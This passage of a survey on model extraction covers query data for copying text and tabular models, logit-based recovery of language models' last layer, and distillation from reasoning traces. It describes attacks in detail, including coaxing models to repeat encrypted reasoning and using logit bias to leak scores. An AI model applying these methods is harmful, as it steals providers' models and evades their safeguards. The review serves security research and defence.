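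The lower levels are less clear. Random words fit the data-free level, since the attacker used no real sentences. Wikipedia text is non-problem-domain data for a classifier of film reviews. But the paragraphs in SQuAD come from Wikipedia, so for that task Wikipedia text is at least problem-domain data, and only the questions are artificial. This may be one reason Wikipedia text beat random words by 7 points on SQuAD but by less than 2 on SST2 and MNLI.

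### Why random words work better than random pixels

Researchers had tried meaningless inputs on image models before. According to Krishna and colleagues, random noise was enough to copy very simple models, but deeper networks tended to put most noise images in a single class. An attacker learns nothing if every query gets the same answer. Noise still worked for some easy tasks. One team used random black-and-white pixels to copy a four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits. Oliynyk and colleagues cite another noise attack that worked on digits but failed on CIFAR-10.

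Random words make better queries than random pixels because a word means something by itself. A single pixel gives an image classifier almost no information, and random neighbours destroy the edges and textures it relies on. A string of random words that happens to include "dreadful" can still lead a sentiment classifier to answer "negative". Shafran and colleagues estimated that a random query has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the target's data distribution for CIFAR-10 images, and a chance a thousand times larger, 0.01%, for MNLI text.

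The rules for building queries also matter. An MNLI model can use overlap to choose among its three answers when the second sentence repeats most of the first, and if a question contains words from the paragraph, a SQuAD model can look for those words. These rules encode knowledge of what the task's inputs look like, although that does not count as knowledge of the data on the data scale.

Pre-training is the third part of the explanation. Krishna and colleagues repeated the SQuAD attack with QANet, a small network that had not been pre-trained as a language model. The table shows QANet's F1 score with and without GloVe, a public list that represents word meanings as numbers. In all three rows, the target model supplied the answers.

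| Training questions | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 79.5 | 70.3 | Not reported |
| Wikipedia text | 58.9 | 54.0 | 86.1 |
| Random words | 55.9 | 43.2 | 79.1 |

QANet reached 79.5 with the original questions, so it had enough capacity for the task, but it lost more than 20 points when the questions were artificial. BERT-large scored 90.6 when trained normally on SQuAD, and lost only 4.5 points with Wikipedia queries and 11.5 with random words. GloVe raised QANet's score by 12.7 points on random words but by only 4.9 on Wikipedia text, which suggests that prior information about word meanings helps most when the queries have no grammar to learn from. A substitute without pretraining has to learn English as well as the task from its queries, even when they are nonsense.

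Using the same network as the target mattered less. When the target was built on the smaller BERT-base, a BERT-large substitute scored 84.2 F1 on SQuAD and a BERT-base substitute scored 83.0. When the target was built on BERT-large, a substitute built on XLNet, a stronger public language model, scored 89.2 F1, compared with 86.1 for a BERT-large substitute.

Nonsense queries have limits, though, because many of a model's answers to them depend on accidents of training. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting point and compared their answers. The five agreed closely on real test questions (90.4 F1), much less on Wikipedia queries (53.0) and least on random words (41.2). Queries on which the five agreed produced better substitutes than an equal number of other queries, but a real attacker usually has no set of similar models to find them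 with. Even these queries made little sense to people. Three volunteers gave the models' exact answer to 22% of the random-word questions on which all five models agreed, whereas they gave the dataset's own answer to 77% of original SQuAD questions.

The attack also depends on how many queries the target answers. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that have no answer in the paragraph, and a target trained on it marked 97.2% of random-word queries as unanswerable. The resulting substitute scored 26.6 F1 on answerable questions, compared with 82.1 for the target. A substitute trained with Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, because the target rejected fewer of them. An attacker could discard the rejected queries and send more, at a higher cost.

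### What counts as original data for a language model

BERT classifiers still have a well-defined training set for their task. A general-purpose language model learns first from an enormous collection of text, then from instructions, conversations and feedback. Its developer rarely publishes all the data for either stage, so neither an attacker nor a researcher classifying the attack can tell how close a set of queries is to the training distribution.

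Much of that text was probably public, which complicates the top level of the scale. Anyone who downloads a large sample of web pages is likely to hold some of the target's original data without knowing which pages they are. Oliynyk and colleagues raise a similar question about image models whose owners collected data from public sources. For a language model, however, holding the pages would be of limited use, because few customers would send a random encyclopedia paragraph as a prompt, even though the model learned from such text.

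With image classifiers, the training data, the customers' inputs and the test set usually resemble one another, so "original data" can refer to all three. With language models, the three differ. Accuracy and fidelity depend on the inputs used for testing, and an attacker who wants to replace a paid service cares about the inputs that its users send, so for most attacks the distribution of user prompts is a better reference than the training text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) already draws its query pool partly from real user instructions, along with questions from standard tests.

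Defenders have also adopted this reference. The method in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares incoming queries with ordinary ones in batches. It converts each query to a list of numbers with a fixed sentence encoder $\phi$, draws $L$ batches $R_1, \dots, R_L$ from a store of ordinary queries, and averages the distance $D$ between them and the incoming batch $T$:

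$$s(T) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} D\big(\phi(T), \phi(R_l)\big)$$

A high score indicates that the batch as a whole differs from normal use, even if each query looks harmless. The same score could also measure how much an attacker knows about the data, instead of leaving this to a judgement about subject matter. An attacker whose prompts are indistinguishable from those of real users has the equivalent of original data, unlike one who sends school exam questions to a customer-service bot. The score would depend on the encoder and on whose prompts serve as the reference.

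With user prompts as the reference, the four levels could be redefined like this:

| Level | Image classifier | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Images from the training distribution | Prompts from the target's own users |
| Problem-domain | Images of the same subject from another collection | Prompts for the same kinds of task from another service's users |
| Non-problem-domain | Images of something else | Prompts for other tasks, or text that nobody wrote as a prompt |
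| Data-free | Synthetic images | Synthetic prompts, or random words |

The first two rows will often be hard to tell apart because services do not publish their users' prompts. A coarser scale may better reflect this uncertainty. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses a single "problem domain" class for data from the same or a similar distribution.

For an image model, the data-free attacker in the last row can use a public generator that draws the target's classes, but there may be no such generator for satellite pictures or medical scans. The alternative is to train a generator from scratch to find images on which the substitute and the target disagree, which usually takes millions of queries. In text, the attacker can ask any capable language model to write a thousand customer complaints or programming questions. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025)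 describes attacks that use generative AI to steal image and text models without real data and perform comparably to methods with access to data. For common uses of a language model, a data-free attacker may well have better queries than one who relies on unrelated text, as can already happen with images.

User prompts are an imperfect reference for two reasons. First, an attacker may want only some of the target's abilities. For an attacker who wants only its programming ability, prompts about recipes waste money, even if half of all customers ask for recipes. The reference should therefore be the prompts for the use the attacker wants to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues discuss the same situation for images, which they call partial stealing, and cite an experiment in which copying only some classes gave better scores for the same number of queries. Second, a few thousand typical prompts can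 show how a model answers, but they cover only a small part of what it learned from its training text. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work by Gudibande and colleagues, who fine-tuned open models to imitate ChatGPT. The copies picked up its style but remained much less reliable on facts.

### Unknown input ranges in tables

In 2021, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues identified a more basic difficulty with tables. An attacker who does not know the original range of each column cannot produce sensible values. Data-free attacks on images usually send inputs with values between 0 and 1. This works because image files store brightness on a known scale, typically 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the network's input range. Tables have no such convention. One column may contain ages, another blood pressure and a third annual income, and the owner normally rescales each before training.

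Suppose a bank's model includes income, with a mean $\mu$ of 40,000 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15,000 in the training data. The bank standardises every income $x$ before passing it to the model:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{x - 40{,}000}{15{,}000}$$

An attacker who borrows the method from images sends incomes between 0 and 1. An income of 0 becomes $-2.6667$ and an income of 1 becomes $-2.6666$, so every query describes an applicant with practically no income, about 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. If incomes followed a bell curve, only about 0.4% of real applicants would have an income that low. However many queries they sent, the attacker would learn nothing about how the bank treats someone who earns 30,000 compared with someone who earns 60,000. If the other columns have the same problem, the applicants' ages will also fall between 0 and 1.

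An attacker can guess the scale of some columns by common sense. Anyone who sees a field called "income" will try thousands instead of fractions, and many services state the units. Specialised or unlabelled columns are harder. Laboratories report blood glucose in two units, for instance, and the numbers differ by a factor of about 18. A plausible range is also not enough, since an attacker who knows that incomes run from 0 to 500,000 and spreads queries evenly will mostly send queries about rich applicants.

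### TEMPEST and public statistics

Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, proposed a way to fill this gap with published averages. Governments and medical journals routinely report the mean and variance of income, height or blood pressure for whole populations. Their attack, TEMPEST, uses these figures to make up artificial rows:

1. For each column, the attacker looks up a mean and a variance and draws values from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. If only the minimum and maximum are available, the attacker draws evenly between them.
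2. The attacker sends the rows in ordinary units, and the service rescales them as it would for any customer.
3. The attacker rescales the same rows for the substitute, by whichever method works best, and trains it on the target's answers.

In the bank example, the attacker would draw incomes from a bell curve around 40,000. The bank would then standardise them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the incomes of real applicants, so the attacker would not need to know the bank's formula.

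Tasumi and colleagues tested TEMPEST on four datasets: personal records (Adult), breast tumours (Cancer), diabetes patients (Diabetes) and heart rhythm disorders (Arrhythmia). The target and substitute models were small neural networks of the same design. The scores below are for an attacker with no additional real rows. They are derived from the gains they report for an attacker who has some.

| Dataset | Columns | Rows | Classes | Target accuracy | Queries | Substitute accuracy | Fidelity |
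|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 32,600 | 2 | 81.7% | 500 | 79.2% | 88.3% |
| Cancer | 32 | 569 | 2 | 98.9% | 500 | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 768 | 2 | 76.1% | 500 | 76.8% | 93.8% |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 452 | 16 | 64.3% | 1,900 | 59.4% | 70.4% |

The substitutes are good copies for so few queries. Using means and variances worked better than using minima and maxima on every dataset, probably because real values cluster around the average. Substitutes also did best when the attacker rescaled the data the same way the owner did.

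A few real rows added little. When a tenth of the attacker's rows were real, accuracy on Cancer rose by 4.9 points at 20 queries but by only 0.01 at 500. On Arrhythmia, however, fidelity was still 6.7 points higher at 1,900 queries. Tasumi and colleagues also compared TEMPEST with an earlier attack by Juuti and colleagues that starts from real training rows, ten per class in most of these tests. With more queries, TEMPEST was more accurate on Diabetes and Arrhythmia, while the earlier attack was more accurate on Adult and Cancer at 2,500 queries. The data scale records what kind of data an attacker has but not how much, and a few original rows may help an attacker no more than good statistics do.

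The comparison with a data-free attack is limited because the baseline attacker never faced the problem that TEMPEST was designed to solve. The baseline drew random numbers between 0 and 1, but Tasumi and colleagues treated them as already rescaled. In the bank example, they would correspond to incomes between 40,000 and 55,000. With that help, the baseline matched TEMPEST's accuracy on Adult and Diabetes, but it did much worse on Arrhythmia, which has 279 columns. An attacker who actually sent incomes between 0 and 1 would presumably have done far worse on all four datasets.

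The "public" statistics were also unusually accurate. Tasumi and colleagues trained the target on one fifth of each dataset and computed the statistics from another fifth, so the statistics described the same population the target had learned from. For a more realistic test, they searched the medical literature for statistics to use against the Diabetes model. They found means and variances for only five of its eight input columns, and only for patients who had diabetes. For the other three columns they drew random values between 0 and 1, which brought back the income problem.

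Accuracy was about 15 points lower, and fidelity about 30 points lower, than when TEMPEST used statistics from the dataset. The substitute recognised every patient with diabetes, but so would a model that gave everyone the diagnosis, and the substitute misdiagnosed many healthy people. Tasumi and colleagues attribute the drop to one-sided statistics, which made nearly all the attacker's rows resemble patients with diabetes and gave the substitute few examples of healthy people to learn from. They expect better results when figures for both groups are available. The test still favoured the attacker in one respect, because the published studies covered the Pima people, the community from which the dataset came.

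On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, TEMPEST reached 35.4% accuracy after 37,500 queries, while the attack that started from real images reached 82.4%. Drawing each pixel separately from its own average produces grey noise, because the averages don't show that dark pixels form connected strokes. Columns in a table also depend on one another, but usually less strictly. Drawing each column separately may produce a row for a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, but most rows will describe people who could exist.

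### Categories, feature interactions and decision trees

Categorical columns, such as occupation and marital status, have no mean, and an invented category is less useful than an invented number because the service may reject it. For these columns of Adult, Tasumi and colleagues picked values at random from real rows, so the attack on that dataset was not strictly data-free. A real attacker could often read the permitted values from the service's input form and get the proportion of each from a census.

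Many tabular models are also collections of decision trees, which defeat a standard technique of data-free image attacks. In these attacks, a generator learns to produce useful queries from the way the target's output changes when an input changes slightly. An attacker who cannot see inside the target estimates this by adding a small step $h$ to column $j$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x)}{h}$$

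Here $e_j$ means that only column $j$ changes. For a neural network, the estimate shows which way to adjust the query. A decision tree that splits income at 30,000 gives the same answer for 42,000 and 42,001, so the estimate is zero almost everywhere and the generator gets no guidance.

TabExtractor, an attack published by Jin, Yin and Tang in 2025, tries to avoid this. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) describes it as generating rows that maximise the entropy of the target's answer, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is highest when the target gives every class the same probability, so the method looks for rows near the boundaries between classes. It does not require the target to be a neural network. Pereira and colleagues object that such a search can concentrate on a few regions and miss others, particularly when there are many columns.

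Their own method, TabKD, concentrates on combinations of columns. A lender's model, for example, may treat applicants over 50 as low-risk only if their debts are small compared with their income. Varying only age or only debt may never reveal this rule. Drawing each column separately, as TEMPEST does, will eventually produce every combination, but rare ones take many draws. A row in the top 2.5% for two independent columns appears about once in 1,600 draws.

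TabKD first trains a substitute on random rows. It then divides each column into eight intervals, or bins, and adjusts their borders so that the target's predictions are similar within a bin and different between bins. Finally, a generator produces rows that spread evenly over all pairs of bins. If $P(k_1, k_2 \mid i, j)$ is the share of rows that fall in bin $k_1$ of column $i$ and bin $k_2$ of column $j$, and $F$ is the number of columns, the generator tries to maximise the average entropy

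$$\frac{1}{\binom{F}{2}} \sum_{i<j} H\big(P(\cdot, \cdot \mid i, j)\big)$$

This measure is greatest when all 64 combinations are equally common for every pair of columns. Calculating it requires only the attacker's own rows and bins, so it needs no gradient from the target. A second term in the generator's objective favours rows on which the substitute and the target disagree. Adult's 14 columns form 91 pairs, which give 5,824 combinations. That number is manageable because each row covers 91 of them. The 279 columns of Arrhythmia would give about 2.5 million combinations.

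Pereira and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets (Adult, credit card defaults, breast cancer and poisonous mushrooms) and four kinds of target model. The targets included XGBoost and random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and TabTransformer, a neural network designed for tables. TabKD had the highest fidelity in 14 of the 16 cases. The table shows the average fidelity of TabKD and TabExtractor over the four datasets.

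| Target | TabExtractor | TabKD |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85.6% | 95.0% |
| XGBoost | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Random forest | 76.3% | 88.6% |
| TabTransformer | 82.4% | 87.2% |

Trees were harder to copy than an ordinary neural network, but they could still be copied. TabKD's lead over the other methods is less certain. Pereira and colleagues had to rebuild TabExtractor from its description because its code was not public. They also gave all the rival methods 9,600 queries, while TabKD trained for 630 steps with 128 rows each. If every row was a new query, TabKD used about 80,000, which may explain part of its lead.

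High fidelity can also mean little when one class is much more common. On the credit dataset, where about 78% of customers did not default, TabExtractor's copy of the neural network had 90.1% fidelity. Its accuracy was 77.9%, no better than predicting "no default" for everyone.

To test the adjustable bins, Pereira and colleagues replaced them with bins of equal width. On Adult, agreement with the XGBoost target fell from 81.1% to 42.0%, and agreement with the TabTransformer target fell from 86.1% to 33.0%. On the mushrooms dataset, whose columns are all categorical, the change made little difference. The drop on Adult supports the idea that bins should follow the target's decisions, but it is suspiciously large. With only two classes, a copy that agrees 33% of the time would agree 67% of the time if its answers were reversed. Poor coverage alone is unlikely to cause that, so the training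 itself probably went wrong.

TabKD also assumes that the scale of each column is known. Its experiments standardised every column, and the method has no step for discovering an unknown range. It chooses good rows once the attacker knows roughly where the data lie, which TEMPEST learns from published statistics. Nobody appears to have combined the two methods. Explanations returned by the target, the subject of *Cutpurse* (2026), could also reveal which columns and ranges matter.

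### Public statistics as a fifth level

Oliynyk and colleagues' definition makes TEMPEST a data-free attack, because the substitute learns from artificial rows. An attack that sends incomes between 0 and 1 is also data-free by this definition, so the scale misses the difference that matters most in a table, which is whether the attacker knows the statistics of each column. There is a good case for making this knowledge a separate level between data-free and problem-domain data. An attacker with problem-domain rows can compute statistics such as averages, but can't recover the rows from them, because the statistics describe each column alone and don't show which values occur together.

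The new level would also be useful for text. For the SQuAD attack, Krishna and colleagues drew random words according to their frequency in Wikipedia. As in TEMPEST, the attacker knows how common each element is but not how the elements combine, and in both cases this was enough to make a reasonable copy. Such knowledge adds almost nothing for images, as the grey noise on MNIST shows, which may be why a scale designed for image classifiers omits it. It would probably be a poor fit for graphs too, because statistics about individual records leave out the links between them.

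The evidence that summary statistics help an attacker more than knowing nothing about the data is indirect, because the only direct comparison gave the attacker without statistics the right scale. The value of statistics also depends on whom they describe. Statistics from the target's own population produced copies that nearly matched the original model on three of the four datasets, whereas statistics for diabetes patients alone produced a copy that made wrong predictions for healthy people. A study that claims this level of attacker knowledge should therefore report where the statistics came from, how many columns they cover and whether they include every class. It should also state separately whether the attacker knows the columns' names, units and permitted values, which are needed to write a valid query. For images, the file format provides this information.

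## What the target returns: labels, text, scores and explanations

In the threat model for image classifiers, a target returns a label, a probability for every class, or a prediction with an explanation. Probabilities rank above labels because the largest probability gives the label, but the label isn't enough to recover the probabilities. Explanations are harder to rank because a map of the image regions that mattered doesn't contain the class probabilities. A service could return such a map with only a label, and the threat model has no clear place for that combination.

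The levels of output defined for image classifiers apply unchanged to text classifiers, and Krishna and colleagues' attacker did nearly as well without the probabilities. The levels need more adaptation for models that generate text and for models of tabular data, where an explanation can be anything from a ranking of columns to an altered row that reverses the prediction.

### What a written answer contains

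A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a logit $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The service usually draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A customer who sees only the text therefore receives a series of labels. A 300-token answer contains 300 labels, each from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

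Sampled text can reveal more about a model's probabilities than an image label can. An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so repeating a query adds no information. A language model can continue the same prompt in different ways, and an attacker can estimate the probability of each continuation by counting how often it appears. If a token has probability $p$, the estimate from $n$ repeats has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.2$, 400 repeats give a standard error of 0.02. Tokens with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear, so the attacker can learn only the likely part of the distribution this way.

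Text can also provide some of the explanatory information that the image threat model treats as a separate level. The owner of an image classifier decides whether customers get explanations, whereas a customer of a language model can ask for one and receive it as text. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but an attacker can still train a substitute on it.

Some services return, or have returned, the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens along with the text. Few, if any, return the logits for the whole vocabulary, which would reveal something about how the model is built.

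### How logits reveal a model's width

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of commercial language models. Just before it chooses a token, a language model has condensed the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g(p)$. The number $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row per token, and it turns the hidden state into logits:

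$$z = W \cdot g(p)$$

The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than $h$. In the LLaMA models, for example, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192. The model therefore computes 32,000 logits from only a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows the effect. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

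Suppose three prompts produce the hidden states $(1, 2)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 5)$. The attacker doesn't see these, only the logits, which form the columns of

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 3 & 4 & 10 \\ 0 & 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column is twice the first column plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every hidden state is a combination of $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$. The rank of $Q$, which is its number of independent columns, stays at two however many more prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker concludes that the width is two.

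In a real model, rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how strongly the answers vary along each independent direction, and looked for the sharpest drop from one value to the next. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at almost exactly 2,048 once they sent slightly more than that many prompts. With fewer prompts, there was no drop. They checked the method on six open models whose widths they knew.

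| Model | True width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The miss on GPT-2 Small turned out to be a fact about the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The same answers reveal the last layer itself, with one ambiguity. For any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$,

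$$W \cdot g(p) = (WG) \cdot (G^{-1} g(p))$$

A model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g(p)$ returns exactly the same logits as the original, so no number of queries can distinguish them. After choosing the best-fitting $G$, Carlini and colleagues found a typical error of 0.00003 to 0.0006 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow the ambiguity. The normalisation step before the last layer places the hidden states on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. The paper also shows that if a narrow nonlinear layer comes before the last one, the logits form a curved surface with fewer dimensions than their rank suggests, and the dimension of that surface reveals the narrow layer.

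### Getting logits from services that do not return them

No commercial model known to Carlini and colleagues returned complete logits. What several did offer was a "logit bias", a setting that lets the customer add a number $b_i$ to the logit of a chosen token to make it more or less likely. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens. With such a bias, the log-probability of token $i$ is

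$$\log p_i = z_i + b_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}$$

Suppose the service returns the five most likely tokens. The attacker gives one reference token $R$ and four other tokens the same large bias, which lifts all five to the top of the list. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes both the bias and the sum:

$$\log p_i - \log p_R = z_i - z_R$$

Each request therefore yields four logits relative to the reference token. Getting relative logits for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests per prompt, but the attacker needs them for only slightly more than $h$ tokens to find the width. Relative logits are enough because subtracting one row of $W$ from all the others doesn't raise the matrix's rank.

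Carlini and colleagues also considered services that accept a logit bias but return no probabilities. If the service always outputs the most likely token, the attacker can raise another token's bias until that token appears instead. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. A text-only service can therefore leak scores through an input setting that has no counterpart in ordinary image classification. A threat model for language models must therefore specify which settings customers can adjust as well as what the service returns.

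The attack extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under 20 dollars and revealed their widths, 1,024 and 2,048. It found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under 200 dollars, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. They had OpenAI's approval, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. These models are now old, so the prices and widths are of historical interest.

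The stolen part was also small. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer is 32,000 by 8,192 and contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model. The layer's width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, but the layer cannot generate text by itself. Earlier attacks had recovered small image-style networks almost completely, working upwards from the input. Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods fail on language models for several reasons, including that the input consists of tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts.

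Most image classifiers in this research don't have the leak. A CIFAR-10 network returns ten logits, while the last hidden layer of a ResNet-34 has 512 numbers, so the logits vary freely and reveal nothing about the 512. A ResNet-34 with 1,000 classes would be exposed like a language model. The image threat model treats probabilities and logits as the same level of access. For a complete list, this is nearly right for language too, since log-probabilities equal logits minus a constant. The threat model should distinguish a complete list, or one the attacker can complete, from a list of only the top few tokens.

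### Reasoning traces

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, lets a substitute practise the steps as well as the final answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, names the use of such traces as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Providers therefore tend to show customers a summary at most. Google's Gemini displayed its traces at first and soon hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to the newsletter post Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

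Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared student models trained on full reasoning traces with students trained on summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, October 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic trained students on the output of its Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a blog post about that account, reports that students trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries. Both companies have an interest in showing that traces deserve protection. The Anthropic figures also show that summaries can still produce a capable student,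 so a service that returns them still gives an attacker more than plain answers.

Keeping a reasoning trace hidden takes more than leaving it out of the answer, because the model needs its earlier reasoning when a task runs over several requests. Anthropic gives the customer the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. The customer cannot read the block but the model can, so an attacker can try to get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign in 2026, in which attackers manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models until the models revealed the protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption.

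According to 许, Anthropic responded in three ways. Newer API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had done to retry an extraction with different wording. A classifier blocks requests such as translating the earlier reasoning into another language or copying it between special tags, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and must pay for blocked requests.

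Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this is a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The figure covers all the methods together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of restricting access to reasoning. It also doesn't measure the quality of the copies. Shafran and colleagues' results on images suggest that an attacker's first examples help far more than later ones. If that holds here, 99% less data could reduce a copy's ability by a much smaller proportion. Distillers can also keep using the data they collected earlier.

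O'Shei reports that in a narrower test, OpenAI's own testers extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects to the policy of hiding reasoning, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and use them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Hiding the trace therefore hurts honest customers much as withholding an explanation does.

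Reasoning traces and logits give an attacker different information, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. A service can return a full trace without any probabilities, or the top probabilities for an answer without a trace. Logits show the relative probability the model assigned to each token and sometimes reveal the width of its last hidden layer, so an attacker who wants the model's dimensions needs them. Traces are better training material, so an attacker who wants to copy the model's abilities would probably prefer them.

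| Output of a language model | What the attacker sees | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The chosen tokens | Answers to imitate; likely tokens' probabilities only through repetition |
| Top log-probabilities | Scores for a few likely tokens | The model's alternatives; all logits if the service also accepts a bias |
| Complete logits | A score for every token | The width, and the last layer up to a change of basis |
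| Reasoning summary | A shortened account of the steps | Some of the method behind the answer |
| Full reasoning trace | The steps as the model wrote them | Training material for the method as well as the answer |

The first three rows form a true ranking, since each output can be worked out from the one below it. The two kinds of reasoning output form a separate ranking, and a study should report its level on both rankings.

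### Scores from tables

For tabular models, how much probabilities help an attacker depends on the kind of model. They matter a great deal against a logistic regression because Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving attack relies on them, whereas they made little difference to an image attacker with good data.

A decision tree commonly returns the share of a leaf's training rows that belonged to each class. If 37 of the 50 training rows in a leaf repaid their loans, every applicant who reaches that leaf gets 0.74. Tramèr and colleagues used this number to identify leaves and trace the tree's tests. The method fails when two leaves share a value, which rounding makes more common. Rounding to whole percentages leaves only 101 possible values, so a tree with several hundred leaves must have many that share one. In a random forest, the probability is an average over many trees and no longer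 identifies a leaf in any one of them.

Explanations show an even wider spread. The image threat model had gradient-based maps in mind, and gradients are extremely revealing for simple models. For the logistic regression $f_1(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta)$, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla f_1(x) = f_1(x)\,\big(1 - f_1(x)\big)\,w$$

An attacker who receives both $f_1(x)$ and the gradient can divide one by the other to get every weight in $w$ and then solve for $\beta$. This takes one query, whereas the attack needs $d + 1$ queries with probabilities alone. *Cutpurse* credits Milli and colleagues with first showing that gradient explanations are enough to reconstruct linear models exactly. It also describes MEGEX, an attack that uses the returned gradients to train a generator of artificial queries, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate gradients by making small changes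 to the input. Neither method helps against a decision tree, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Services that explain tree-based decisions use other kinds of explanation.

### Exact copies of trees from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that changes the prediction, ideally the closest one. A rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of 41,000. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed that a strong enough source of such answers lets an attacker copy a decision tree, or a whole ensemble of trees, without a single error. They assume an oracle, meaning a service that always answers correctly, which solves

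$$\mathcal{O}_d(f, x, \mathcal{E}) \in \underset{x' \in \mathcal{E}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The attacker submits a row $x$ and a region $\mathcal{E}$ of possible rows. The oracle returns the row in $\mathcal{E}$ that is closest to $x$, under the distance $d$, and has a different prediction from $x$. If there is none, the attacker learns that every row in $\mathcal{E}$ has the same prediction as $x$.

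Their Tree Reconstruction Attack works through the input space region by region:

1. Take a region, starting with the entire input space, and query the target at its centre.
2. Ask the oracle for the nearest row in the region with a different prediction.
3. If one exists, note which columns changed and cut the region at their new values. Put the pieces on the list of regions to examine.
4. If none exists, record the region as a finished leaf.
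5. Stop when the list is empty.

Suppose a lender approves a loan when income is above 40 and debt is at most 70, both in thousands and both between 0 and 100. The attacker starts at the centre, income 50 and debt 50, which is approved. The closest refusal is at income 40, so the attacker splits the space there. The oracle finds no approval in the low-income region, so that region needs no more requests. The centre of the other region, income 70 and debt 50, is also approved, and the closest refusal within that region is just above a debt of 70. The attacker splits the region there, and the oracle shows that each piece has only one outcome. After five requests, the attacker has the lender's rule and proof that nothing is missing.

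Random forests and other tree ensembles also divide the input space by thresholds on single columns, so a single large tree can represent any of them. The attack returns such a tree, which is functionally equivalent to the owner's model but doesn't reveal the original set of trees. If the attacker runs out of queries early, the unfinished regions have provisional labels and the copy is still usable.

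The number of requests can explode. If column $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds, the worst case is

$$2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i + 1) - 1$$

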